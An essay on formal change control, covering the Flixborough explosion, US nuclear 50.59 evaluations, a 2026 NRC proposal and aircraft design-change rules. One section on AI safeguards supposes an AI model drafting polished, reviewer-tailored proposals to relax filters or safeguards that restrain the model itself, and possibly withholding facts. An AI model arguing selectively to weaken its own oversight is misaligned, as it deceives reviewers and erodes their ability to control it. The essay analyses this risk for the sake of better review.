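# Formal change control for safety-critical systems and for AI safeguards

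## What change control is and what it protects

Change control is a rule that people may alter a system only after a written proposal, a review and an approval. Nuclear plants, aircraft manufacturers and many software organisations work under some version of it; chemical engineers call theirs management of change. It covers equipment such as pumps and pipes, and usually documents such as operating procedures, test methods and the calculations that show a design to be safe. It protects an earlier judgement by competent people who examined the system and found it safe enough to run. Any later repair, upgrade or shortcut can make that judgement out of date without anyone noticing.

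### Flixborough, 1974

On 1 June 1974 an explosion wrecked a chemical works near Flixborough, England, where Nypro made a raw material for nylon. It killed 28 people on the site and injured 36 others. The report of a government-appointed Court of Inquiry, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), traced the explosion to a pipe that Nypro's own staff had designed, built and fitted two months earlier.

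The process ran hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through a chain of six reactors, each slightly lower than the one before. On the evening of 27 March staff found the fifth reactor leaking, and the next morning the plant manager found a crack in it about six feet long. Managers met that day and decided to remove the reactor, bridge the gap with a bypass pipe and restart. They focused on losing as little time as possible. The court found that nobody in the room thought of the bypass as more than a "routine plumbing job".

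The reactor openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The two reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe needed a dog-leg, with flexible steel bellows at either end. Staff checked that a 20-inch pipe would carry the flow and that a straight one would hold the pressure, but nobody worked out what the pressure would do to a bent pipe between two bellows. It produced a thrust of about 38 tonnes and tended to make the pipe buckle. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide, which warned against using two bellows out of line without proper support, and nobody pressure-tested the assembly before fitting it. It was ready by the evening of 29 March, a day after the meeting. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, lists the lack of a full assessment of consequences first among the technical failings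 in its *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*.

The bypass then worked for two months, holding at the normal pressure of 8.8 kg/cm² (one kg/cm² is roughly one bar). Calculations after the accident, according to The Chemical Engineer (2024), put its likely point of failure at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, and the plant's safety valves opened at 11. Pressure could run above normal during start-up, and one technician used to let it reach about 9.2 before venting. The court saw no danger in this in the plant as designed, because the valves would release any serious excess. But the valve setting had not been changed when the bypass was installed, so the bypass would fail before the valves opened. On 1 June the pressure and temperature went higher than at any time since the change, though no higher than careful operators might allow, and the bypass tore open.

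So a modification needs its own review, however good the original design was. The court recommended that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standards as the original plant, and that a recognised competent person inspect any hazardous pressure system after a significant modification and before restart. British regulations already covered modifications to steam boilers, but not to a chain of vessels full of hot cyclohexane. Mundy (2024) observes in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster* that few people in 1974 appreciated the idea of managing change. The crack also came from an improvised fix. Staff had sprayed the reactor with cooling water to deal with an earlier small leak, and nitrates in the water corroded the stressed steel until it split.

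### The parts that every regime shares

The baseline is the approved written description of the system, against which reviewers compare a proposed change. For a US nuclear plant, this is the safety analysis report, which describes the plant and its accident analyses. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the federal rule for nuclear plants, the baseline includes equipment, operating procedures and the calculations showing that the equipment will do its job. In *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, Thompson (1997) told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that plants' reports might omit past modifications, in which case later changes to the same equipment could fall outside the rule.

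A proposal describes the proposed change and the reason for it. Screening, the first check, determines whether the proposal needs a full evaluation. A proposal that is screened out gets no further scrutiny, so screening mistakes are the easiest to miss. NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), written for its inspectors, warns that a word search of the safety analysis report can overlook a change that affects other equipment. The Flixborough safety valves would have been an example of this.

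Next comes the approval threshold, the test that decides whether the organisation may approve the change itself or must ask an outside authority. Someone then reviews the change, and someone records the decision and the reasons for it. A later audit lets outsiders check whether the decision was right. Missing records can slow an investigation. The Flixborough inquiry spent almost a week of hearings on the exact form of the scaffolding under the bypass, because nobody had drawn it.

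For aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes to Type Certificates* divides design changes into minor and major. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, leaves that classification to the manufacturer if the manufacturer holds the type certificate, which is the approval of the aircraft's design. For software, the Missouri Office of Administration summarises guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Under that guidance, staff propose, review, analyse, test and approve a change before making it, then monitor the system against its approved baseline.

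| Part | US nuclear plants | US aircraft | Software under NIST guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Safety analysis report | Certified type design | Approved secure configuration |
| Proposal | Change to plant, procedure or analysis | Change to the type design | Formal change request |
| Screening | Does it affect a design function, or the analysis behind one? | Minor or major? | Is it a type of change that the organisation controls? |
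| Approval threshold | Eight criteria, plus any change to limits written into the license | Any appreciable effect on airworthiness makes a change major | Set by the organisation |
| Reviewer | Plant staff; above the threshold, the NRC | Minor: a method the FAA accepts. Major: FAA approval | The organisation's change control body |
| Record | Written evaluation, kept until the license ends | Supporting data and a statement of compliance | Documented decision |
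| Later audit | Report to the NRC at least every 24 months | FAA can require design changes to correct an unsafe condition | Monitoring for unauthorised changes |

The software column lists no outside authority. CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces the NIST control on configuration changes, which has blanks for each organisation to fill in with its own review body, the security and privacy representatives who must sit on it, and the automatic response to an unauthorised change. Some companies fill the first blank with a change advisory board, a committee outside the development team that reviews software changes before release. AI developers start from this tradition because they are software companies.

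### Whether a change is safe, and who may approve it

Whether a change is safe is a separate question from whether the engineers considering it are entitled to approve it. The two questions sound alike, and people who confuse them get into trouble.

The final draft of the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), the US nuclear industry's own manual, separates the question of whether a change is safe from the question of whether it needs NRC approval. Plant staff first establish through ordinary engineering work that the change is safe and effective. They then apply the federal criteria to determine whether they need a license amendment, a change to the plant's license that the NRC must approve before the modification goes ahead. A safe change can still need an amendment. Thompson had made the same point three years earlier, calling the rule a "regulatory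 threshold" rather than a test of safety.

Until 1999, a change that crossed the threshold was said to involve an "unreviewed safety question", which sounds like a finding that something is wrong. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) dropped the phrase so that nobody would confuse a determination of safety with a determination that the NRC had to approve the change. It also removed the word "safety" from "safety evaluation".

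One of the commission's worked examples shows the difference. A plant's safety analysis report uses a damping value of 0.5 percent to calculate how an earthquake would load the pipes. The plant's engineers would like to use 2 percent, which gives lower stresses. They may be right about the physics, and the change would not alter the pipes. They must still ask permission, because the damping value is part of the method of evaluation, the calculation used to show that the pipes were acceptable. If a company could change that method whenever its engineers felt sure, the calculation would no longer constrain the company.

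Someone may hear "no amendment needed" and take it to mean "safe", though the threshold does not measure safety. Capable people are more tempted by the opposite mistake, which is to think that once they have shown a change is safe, they don't need to ask for approval. They then treat their confidence as authority, and the surer an engineer is, the less likely anyone outside is to see the argument. The NRC guidance for inspectors rules out one reasonable-sounding version of this mistake. A plant may not combine a harmful change with an unrelated beneficial one and call the result an improvement; reviewers assess each change separately unless the two are functionally inseparable. The combined result might well be an improvement, but the plant does not have the authority to decide that alone.

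Change control has drawbacks, and some of them affect safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute complained that under the old rule plants prepared license amendments for many changes of little or no consequence, and withdrew some beneficial changes when they learned that these would need amendments too. The institute represents the plants and had an interest in a lighter rule, but the effect it describes is plausible, because a threshold low enough to require review of every change will delay good repairs along with bad ones.

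### Three kinds of advocate

An advocate is a person or AI system that argues for a change, whether sincerely or not. Most changes need one because somebody has to propose them. Advocates can go wrong in different ways, and a procedure that prevents one of these problems may not prevent another.

A concealing advocate knowingly withholds from reviewers a fact that counts against the change. Institutions have long countered this with inspections, sworn statements, records that somebody can check later, and punishment. A selective advocate writes a proposal in which every statement is true, but leaves out a test that went badly or starts the comparison from the most flattering year. Checking the proposal line by line won't reveal this, so reviewers need all the evidence and somebody whose job is to look for what is missing.

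An advocate can also be sincere and wrong, as happened at Flixborough. The court absolved everyone of knowingly taking a risk with the workers' safety and found no evidence that Nypro put production first. But it did find that the desire to resume production had led the managers to overlook the hazards, rather than weigh them and decide to go ahead. The engineer for that part of the plant, a Mr Blackman, was the only person at the meeting who was seriously worried about restarting without knowing why the reactor had cracked. According to the court, his worry about the crack and about how to remove the reactor helped to distract him from the pipe.

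An advocate who sincerely believes a change is safe is the hardest test of a procedure, because he is hiding nothing and has no doubts to disclose. Cross-examination shows that he is honest, and reviewers reasonably count that in his favour. They also often share his training and so his blind spot. Nypro's works engineer had left early in 1974 and the company had not replaced him. The general works manager and the managing director were both chemical engineers, and nobody on site had the mechanical training and standing to object. Mr Hughes, an outside engineer from the National Coal Board, was available for advice, but nobody asked him because nobody thought there was a question. He told the inquiry that, if asked, he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors and finding the cause of the crack before any restart.

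A form asking whether the bypass was a significant modification would not necessarily have saved them, because the managers might honestly have answered "no". A drawing, a pressure test, a look at the manufacturer's guide and a signature from a qualified mechanical engineer could have helped, if these steps had been required whether or not anyone felt uneasy. The Department of Employment report concluded that Nypro's engineers would have learned from the guide alone that their assembly was unsafe. The court also believed that a few days' delay would probably have brought some of the problems to light, though it could not be certain.

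### AI safeguards

An AI safeguard is anything meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. For example, a misuse filter scores each request for signs of misuse, such as weapons work, and blocks those that score above a threshold. Changing that one number from 0.5 to 0.7 makes the filter block fewer legitimate chemists, but it also lets through more of the people the filter is meant to stop. User complaints will have revealed the first problem, but they won't reveal the second, because the people who now get through won't complain.

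A system prompt, the text a developer places before each conversation to tell a model how to behave, is even easier to alter, because anyone with access can reword a sentence. Nobody can calculate beforehand what the new wording will do across millions of conversations, so the only way to find out is to test it.

In a written commitment to pause, a developer publicly promises to stop training or releasing a model if tests show that it has reached some dangerous level of ability. The developer can weaken this promise without changing any software, by redefining the level or substituting an easier test. The nuclear rule addresses the same problem by including procedures and methods of evaluation in the baseline, so that changes to documents are controlled as well as changes to physical equipment.

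The advocate for any of these changes may now be an AI system. Developers already use models to write code, analyse test results and draft documents, so a model could also prepare a proposal to relax a filter. Reviewers have always treated a careful, well-made argument as some evidence that its author did the work and got it right, but that evidence is weaker when the author is a capable model. The same model can write equally polished cases for a threshold of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.3, and can prepare answers to the objections that a particular reviewer is known to raise. In some cases the safeguard will be one that restrains the model itself. Reviewers can't discount everything a model writes, because some of its proposals will be improvements, and they can't count on knowing whether a particular model is a reliable advocate. Investigators can ask an engineer what he knew and when, and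 check the answer against his colleagues' memories. It is much harder to establish whether a model withheld a fact, overlooked it or failed to recognise that it mattered, so the review has to work in all three cases.

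## How a US nuclear plant decides whether a modification needs approval

The federal rule on modifications at US nuclear plants dates from 1962 and is known as 10 CFR 50.59, or simply 50.59. It lets the company that runs a plant change equipment and procedures without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), provided that each change stays below an approval threshold. The company's own engineers decide whether it does, and usually nobody outside the company has to agree before the work goes ahead. NRC inspectors can read the engineers' reasoning afterwards. The company that ran San Onofre, a California plant, reviewed its replacement steam generators itself under this rule, and they later failed.

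### From design work to written evaluation

Engineers first do ordinary design work to show that the modification will work safely. Most plants' licenses also require an on-site group to review changes to equipment that affects safety, even equipment that the safety analysis report does not mention. Under the NRC's guidance for inspectors, 50.59 is one of several reviews, and a plant that passes it must still complete the others.

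The engineers then ask whether 50.59 applies. Emergency plans, for example, have their own change rule. Maintenance falls outside 50.59 because it returns the plant to its previous configuration. However, a temporary alteration made for maintenance needs a 50.59 review if the plant expects to run with it for more than 90 days.

While the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) was drafting its manual, NRC staff objected that a plant might load a new kind of fuel and call it maintenance on the reactor core. Pietrangelo (1999), replying for the institute, agreed that a new fuel design would not count as maintenance. Thompson told the commission that a plant also in effect changes its design if it finds equipment that no longer matches the safety analysis report and passes up the first reasonable chance to repair it. The plant must then evaluate the result.

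Next, the engineers screen the proposal to decide whether it needs a full evaluation. It does unless they can rule out an adverse effect on a design function, on the way the plant performs or controls that function, or on an analysis showing that the function will be achieved. A design function is a job that the safety analysis relies on, such as delivering cooling water at a certain rate.

A plant must consider the effects of a modification even if the safety analysis report doesn't mention the altered part. In one of the NRC's examples, the report describes a pump but not its bearings. A plant that changes the bearings must still check whether the pump will perform as described. NEI's draft manual gave a less obvious example, in which adding heat load to a heat exchanger with no safety role can leave the cooling system less able to cool equipment that does have one.

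When the NRC rewrote the rule in 1999, it explained that plants must keep written evaluations only for changes that went through the full evaluation. The periodic report to the NRC covers the same changes. If a plant wrongly decides during screening that a change doesn't need the full evaluation, the change will be missing from both documents, where the NRC would be most likely to notice it.

One more check can settle the matter early. Every license includes technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the plant operates. If the modification would require a change to those limits, the plant needs a license amendment and there is no point in going further. Otherwise the engineers write an evaluation against eight criteria. Under the NRC's current text, the plant needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

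1. Make an accident that the safety analysis report already covers more than minimally more frequent.
2. Make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely.
3. More than minimally increase the radiation dose that people would receive from an accident already in the report.
4. More than minimally increase the dose from an equipment malfunction already in the report.
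5. Create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover.
6. Create the possibility of a malfunction whose result differs from any in the report.
7. Exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material.
8. Depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses to show that the plant is safe.

The engineers must answer each question on its own. They cannot offset a more frequent accident with a smaller dose when it happens.

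Some of the criteria are narrower than they look. A new cause of a familiar accident does not make it a different type of accident, though it may make the accident more frequent. Likewise, the criterion on malfunctions depends on the result, not the cause. Suppose a plant switches from an analogue to a digital controller for its feedwater, the water that goes to the steam generators. The new components can fail for reasons the old ones could not. But if, at worst, a failure would send too much water, send too little, or leave the flow stuck where it was, and the report already covers all of these, the result is not different.

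The criterion on barriers is stricter because it does not allow even a minimal increase beyond their design limits. At a power reactor, the barriers are generally the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor coolant system and the containment building. Their design limits are figures such as a maximum pressure, usually well short of the point of failure. A plant must seek approval even to tighten one of these limits, because the NRC regards any alteration of the limit as a fundamental change to the design.

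### After the evaluation

If the answer to all eight questions is no, the plant may go ahead. If any answer is yes, it must obtain an amendment before putting the change into effect. Large modifications can take months or years to install, and companies asked the NRC whether they could start while waiting for the amendment. The NRC agreed, provided that installing and testing the equipment did not themselves need approval. If the NRC then refuses the amendment, the company may have paid for equipment it cannot use.

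Skipping a required amendment is a violation even when the modification turns out to be sound. Travers (1999), in *Final Rule*, recommended a Severity Level III violation (Level I is the most serious) for changes that the NRC would have rejected and for changes that it could have accepted only after a substantial review. NRC staff wanted to preserve the agency's chance to review such changes in advance.

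When a change needs no license amendment, the plant keeps a written evaluation with the reasons. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the license ends, and records of changed procedures and of tests for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of the evaluation. The NRC may therefore not learn of a modification until the plant has been running with it for almost two years.

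### Why the NRC rewrote the test in 1999

The older version of the rule was stricter as written. A plant needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", or if the change reduced a "margin of safety". The rule did not define a margin of safety or specify where to measure it from.

In 1995 the NRC recognised that Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, had been refuelling in a way that its safety analysis did not support. The plant routinely moved all the fuel in its core to the storage pool, while the analysis assumed that only part of it would normally be moved. The discovery raised questions about the rule that let plants make changes without NRC approval, and NRC staff began reviewing how the rule worked in practice.

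Plants and the regulator interpreted the threshold for approval differently. According to Thompson's 1997 paper, the regulator's staff held that a change needed approval if it raised any calculated dose above the figure in the safety analysis report, or if there was any uncertainty about whether it made an accident more likely. Many plants followed an industry guide that allowed some increases in dose, and Thompson warned that they could face enforcement action for doing so. But he also reported that the staff had concerns about only a small subset of the changes that plants evaluated, and that the guide was very likely to identify the significant ones.

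The NRC could either enforce the strict wording, which would have brought it many applications of little importance, or change it. In March 1998 the commission told its staff to draft a rule that allowed "minimal" increases, and a staff paper, NRC (1999), explains that "minimal" meant greater than negligible. The commission reasoned that the original safety reviews had been too coarse for a small increase to matter. Those reviews had sorted accidents into broad classes, such as those likely to happen more than once and those not likely to happen in the life of the plant. They had also set dose limits conservatively.

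Sixty organisations and individuals commented on the draft rule, and 40 of them endorsed NEI's comments. NEI proposed replacing the vague "margin of safety" with the design limits of the barriers, and the final rule adopted much of that idea. The NRC also added the criterion on methods of evaluation, which several commenters had opposed. The rule came out in October 1999 but took effect only after the NRC had approved guidance for it. NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000) endorsed NEI's manual, NEI 96-07, as one acceptable way to comply. NEI described the manual in its final draft as a refinement of long-standing practice.

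### How much is a minimal increase?

The NRC sets no numerical threshold for an increase in accident frequency. It asks whether an increase is discernible and attributable to the change, and does not require a calculation.

NEI's draft manual proposed that a change would need approval if it more than doubled the likelihood of a malfunction. NRC staff thought this reasonable for a single component but asked at what level a plant should apply it. For example, a plant that changes a circuit breaker on an emergency diesel generator could look for a doubling in failures of the breaker, the diesel, or the whole electrical system, and a doubling for the breaker might hardly change the system's likelihood of failure. NEI settled on the component if the change affects one component, and on the whole train of equipment if the change affects several trains that back each other up.

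The test for radiation dose is the most exact. Under this test, a plant can increase the dose without asking for approval if the increase is no more than minimal. NEI (2011), in a draft appendix for newer reactor designs, defines this as at most 10 percent of the difference between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit.

Suppose the limit is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) for a person at the edge of the zone around the reactor, and the safety analysis report calculates a dose of 5 rem for a certain accident. The difference is 20 rem. The plant may raise the calculated dose by up to a tenth of that difference, from 5 to 7 rem, without an amendment. The allowance shrinks as the calculated dose approaches the limit, so a plant already at 20 rem could add only 0.5 rem.

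The test depends more on the size of the increase in calculated radiation dose than on the final dose. A plant needs approval if the increase exceeds a tenth of the gap between its current dose and the limit. In the NRC's examples for a fuel-handling accident, where the limit is 300 rem to the thyroid, a plant may go from 50 to 70 rem without approval. Another plant needs approval to go from 25 to 65 rem, although it would finish lower, because its increase of 40 rem exceeds the permitted 27.5. In a third example, the limit for control room operators is 5 rem, and a plant that calculates 4 rem needs approval to go to 4.5 because the permitted increase is only 0.1 rem.

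### Ten small steps

A plant submits updates to its safety analysis report only periodically, and it may make dozens of changes between updates. Paragraph (c)(3) of the rule requires engineers to treat the report as if it already included those changes, so they evaluate each new change against a baseline that includes the earlier ones.

The NRC wanted engineers to judge each proposal against the plant as it exists now, using complete and accurate information. Comparing it with the plant as first licensed could hide a conflict with an earlier modification.

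But a moving baseline also lets each small increase build on the last. In the example above, the first change raises the dose from 5 to 7 rem. That leaves 18 rem below the limit, so the next change may add 1.8 rem. Each maximum increase leaves 90 percent of the remaining difference, so after n such increases the dose is 25 − 20 × 0.9ⁿ rem.

| Maximum-size changes so far | Calculated dose (rem) | Largest next increase (rem) |
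|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 18.0 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 22.6 | 0.2 |

Ten changes bring the dose to about 18 rem, which uses up 65 percent of the original difference. A single modification with the same effect would clearly need an amendment. A series of such changes never brings the dose to 25 rem, but it can use up most of the margin that existed when the NRC licensed the plant.

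Other limits would usually stop the series much sooner. The NRC's handbook for its reviewers sets lower guideline doses for the more likely accidents, and a plant may not exceed them without approval. For the fuel-handling accident, the guideline is 75 rem to the thyroid, a quarter of the full limit. If the same fraction applied to the 25 rem limit, the plant in the example would have to stop at 6.25 rem, before completing its first step. For some steam generator tube ruptures, the guideline is a tenth of the full limit. The whole series is possible only for the accidents with no such guideline, which are the most severe and least likely.

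The control room limit applies separately, and a modification that releases more radioactivity outside may well expose the operators too. There is no allowance for even minimal changes to the design limits for the barriers. Each modification also has to meet engineering codes and have its own purpose. Ten modifications that each use the full allowance for the same accident would be unlikely unless someone planned them.

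The moving baseline affects more than doses. In another NRC example, a safety analysis report gives the flow from a plant's emergency feedwater pumps as 700 gallons a minute, but tests show that the pumps can now deliver only 500. The plant reruns its accident analyses with the same method and finds that 500 is enough to keep every barrier within its design limits. It may then leave the worn pumps alone and change the figure in the report to 500. This decision is defensible, but it removes 200 gallons a minute of spare capacity from the baseline without outside approval, and engineers who assess the next modification will start from 500.

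The NRC's 1998 draft would have required plants to describe, in each update of the safety analysis report, how every change had affected the probability and consequences of accidents and the relevant margins. The NRC proposed this because many minimal increases could add up. Many commenters called the requirement burdensome and unnecessary, and some feared they would have to quantify increases they had judged only qualitatively. The NRC dropped the requirement, saying that its specific criteria and the existing duty to update the report made the extra burden unwarranted.

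For doses, that answer is fairly convincing. The updated report has to carry the current figure, so an inspector who compares it with an old edition will see that 5 has become 18. Likelihoods are harder to compare because, where engineers have judged them in words, there may be no figure. The factor-of-two guideline also lacks the dose test's built-in limit on repeated increases, because the permitted step does not shrink. On paper, the guideline would allow ten successive doublings, making a malfunction about a thousand times more likely, though design standards and requirements for backup equipment should stop the increases long before then.

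### Changing the calculation instead of the plant

All of these comparisons depend on a calculation, and the NRC described how a company could get past them in two steps, neither of which looks alarming by itself. First, the company revises its analysis so that the same equipment appears to be further from a limit, and enters the new analysis in its safety analysis report. Later, it proposes a modification that would have needed approval under the old analysis but does not under the new one.

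Under the eighth criterion, a plant may alter part of a method without approval only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". A result is conservative if the new method puts the plant closer to the limit than the old one did. A change that puts the plant further from the limit usually needs approval. "Essentially the same" covers differences within the margin of error. NEI's draft gives the example of running a program on a workstation instead of a mainframe, where the answers differ by less than 1 percent, the margin of error for the calculation.

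The plant may also switch to a different method that the NRC has already approved for that use, but it must adopt the whole method. In the NRC's damping example, a plant wanted to use 2 percent damping instead of 0.5 percent in its earthquake calculations. If the NRC had approved another method that used 2 percent together with certain other assumptions, the plant could switch to that method only if it adopted those assumptions too.

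The criterion covers the method of analysis, not inputs such as temperatures, flow rates and dimensions. Changing an input counts as a change to the plant, so the other seven criteria apply. For example, a plant that installs a more accurate instrument may use the new instrument's smaller error in its analysis. But if it keeps the old instrument and stops allowing for the error, it has departed from the method and must ask for approval.

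Five commenters argued that the NRC did not need to control methods because the limits were already conservative. The commission replied that control was essential, especially since the new rule gave plants more freedom elsewhere by relaxing the test on increases and moving the test on margins out to the design limits. Those changes were acceptable partly because the old methods contained conservative assumptions. Later NRC guidance discusses departures from methods separately, beginning with recent reviews of plants' screenings and evaluations.

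In 1997, NRC staff took the position that a plant deciding whether a change needs approval must use one valid method, such as one the NRC has already approved, to analyze the plant both as it was before the change and as it would be afterwards. The plant may not compare a result from one method with a result from another.

A new calculation method can hide the dose that a modification adds. Suppose an old method gives a dose of 5 rem for the existing plant, and a more realistic method gives 4 rem for the plant with the proposed modification. The dose seems to have fallen, but the new method gives only 1 rem for the unmodified plant. The modification therefore adds 3 rem, more than the 2.4 rem that the test allows with a limit of 25 rem. An engineer could present the misleading comparison in good faith, and a reviewer who checked only its two calculations would find no error in either.

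To find out whether two methods give essentially the same answer, engineers must run both on the same plant under the same conditions. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a difference in the results comes from the method or the plant.

### The 2026 proposal

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would loosen both parts of this system, the minimal-increase test and the control of methods. It is part of a much larger package. President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations in May 2025, and Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, puts the resulting document at 553 pages. The NRC estimates that the package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion.

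The first change would let plants use a probabilistic risk assessment to judge whether a modification causes more than a minimal increase in accident frequency or malfunctions. This is a model that estimates how often different chains of failures would damage the reactor core or release a large amount of radioactivity early in an accident. If the model showed only a very small rise in these two frequencies, the plant could treat the increase as minimal. The model would have to cover the modification fully, and the NRC would have to have accepted the model in an earlier application. The plant would also have to preserve its safety margins and its defence in depth, the several independent layers of protection against an accident. Plants could still use engineering judgement instead, and the other six criteria would stay.

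In 1999 the commission had refused to allow this. The rule dealt with a fixed list of accidents that the plant was designed to withstand, while the risk models also covered worse ones, and the commission thought combining the two would require a more fundamental revision. The NRC now argues that the models have matured and that it has relied on them for years in areas such as fire protection and maintenance. The models can also reveal weaknesses that the fixed list misses. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, the agency had already moved in this direction in June 2026, when it endorsed another NEI method, with clarifications, as an alternative to the 50.59 criteria.

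A test based on the whole plant's total risk could give a different answer from a test on one component. Suppose that failures of a certain pump account for 1 percent of the calculated frequency of core damage. A change that made those failures four times as likely would raise the total by about 3 percent. The plant would have to seek approval under the factor-of-two guideline, but might not under the new route if the other conditions held. Supporters of risk models would say this is the purpose of the reform, since the pump contributes little to the danger. That argument is sound as long as the model is right about the pump. If the model understates the pump's importance, it will also understate the risk of the change, and the plant could then make the change without outside review.

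The second change would let a plant alter its methods of evaluation without seeking approval for each alteration, under a credibility programme that the NRC had approved. The programme would cover verification (checking that the software solves its equations correctly), validation (comparing its predictions with measurements) and uncertainty quantification (estimating how far wrong it could be). The NRC would approve the programme separately for each method, because it considers a single generic process unsuitable for such different kinds of calculation. A new method would then have to meet the programme's standards.

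The agency's main reason is that computing has improved greatly since many plants wrote their safety analyses. A better model usually gives a more realistic answer, which is often further from the limit, so the present rule requires the plant to apply for an amendment. The NRC says this requirement discourages plants from adopting better tools and uses up staff time on applications that improve the analysis. It points to guidance on assessing the credibility of models that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in 2023. It also expects the change to help new types of reactor, which start with little operating data and will need to revise their methods as they collect more.

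These drawbacks are real, and a method is not safer just because it is old. But in 1999 the NRC held that the caution built into approved methods helped justify the freedom it was granting elsewhere. The new programme would test whether a method is credible, and the agency says its attention would shift away from the "inherent conservatisms" of particular methods. A more accurate method can still reduce the caution that an earlier decision relied on.

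Selection is another difficulty, because companies would choose whether to have a programme and which models it covered. A company could reasonably start with the analyses where its plant has the least margin, since better tools would help most there. Each new method might be sound, while the updates as a whole shifted results in the company's favour. Approval of the programme would not by itself reveal this pattern. Someone would have to check which of the plant's analyses the company had updated, which it had left alone, and how far the results had moved. A credible new method also would not remove the need to run the same method on the plant before and after a modification.

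The proposal was formally published on 16 July, with public comments due by 31 August (Nuclear News, 2026, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*). It was still pending in late October. On 22 October, the NRC completed a different rule, which lets applicants for new reactors use test data from government demonstration projects (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). That was the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations to become final under the president's order (Hale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*). Until the NRC finalizes the July proposal, plants must continue to apply the current eight criteria.

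## How a design change to an aircraft is approved

Aircraft manufacturers have less freedom than nuclear plants to approve their own changes. Every major change to the design of a US aircraft must be approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or by someone acting on its behalf, who is often one of the manufacturer's own employees. The manufacturer may also be allowed to show that the change meets safety rules from several decades ago instead of today's.

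### Approving the design and each change to it

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. To get one, the manufacturer must show that the design meets the airworthiness rules, which cover requirements from the strength of the wings to how quickly passengers can get out. Each aircraft built to the design then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

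The FAA amends its airworthiness rules over the years, often after accidents, so a type certificate records which version of each rule the design had to meet. This list is called the certification basis. A manufacturer can usually keep building an old design to the old rules. The approved design and its certification basis together form the baseline for later changes.

A manufacturer first classifies a proposed change as minor or major. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. The manufacturer may approve a minor change before sending the FAA any data, if it uses a method the FAA accepts.

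For a major change, the company that holds the type certificate normally applies to amend it. Another company, such as a workshop that turns old passenger jets into freighters, applies for a supplemental type certificate, which covers only the modification. Either way, the applicant must supply the data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, explain to the FAA how it did so, and sign a statement of compliance. The evidence may come from flight tests, ground tests, calculations or similarity to a design the FAA has already approved.

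A few changes are too big for this route. Under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, the applicant must apply for a new type certificate if the change is so extensive that nearly all the compliance work must be redone. The FAA's examples include going from four engines to two, moving the wing from the top of the fuselage to the bottom, and redesigning the aircraft to fly faster than sound.

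### Today's rules or older ones?

The changed product rule, section 21.101, is a compromise between keeping the original certification basis for every change and applying all the modern rules to every change. Under the first approach, a manufacturer could modify a design for fifty years without meeting a modern rule, while under the second, replacing the brakes might mean redesigning the doors. The FAA adopted the present version in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and making repeated changes to old ones.

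The rule starts from the latest standards, and an applicant who wants to use older ones must qualify for an exception. FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) turns the rule into eight steps, with these questions at the centre:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the change significant? | Go on | Older rules |
| Does it affect this area of the aircraft? | Go on | Older rules for this area |
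| Would today's rule add materially to safety? | Go on | Older rule |
| Would it be practical to meet today's rule? | Today's rule | Older rule |

An applicant using older rules can never go back further than the existing certification basis. The FAA also checks at the end that the chosen rules are adequate. For example, an aircraft certified before there were rules on lightning protection for electronics might get a new electronic display of airspeed and altitude. The FAA would apply the lightning rules to the display even if the change was not significant.

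A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind its original certification. The FAA publishes long lists of examples. Lengthening the cabin is significant, and so is raising the design weight or the engine thrust by more than 10 percent. Replacing steel brakes with carbon ones is not significant, and neither is fitting a new cabin interior without changing the fuselage length.

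The procedure has two rules to prevent applicants from getting under these thresholds by splitting a large change into small ones. Changes that depend on one another count as a single group, so a redesigned floor that is not significant by itself is significant as part of a conversion from passengers to cargo. The applicant must also add earlier changes of the same kind to the proposed one. In the FAA's example, a proposed 5 percent increase in weight follows increases of 4 and 3 percent. The FAA treats this as an increase of about 12 percent, which is over the 10 percent threshold.

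The count includes all changes made since the applicant last updated the certification basis for that area. This catches gradual drift better than the nuclear rule's moving baseline, but it works only if someone has tracked the earlier changes and recognises them as relevant.

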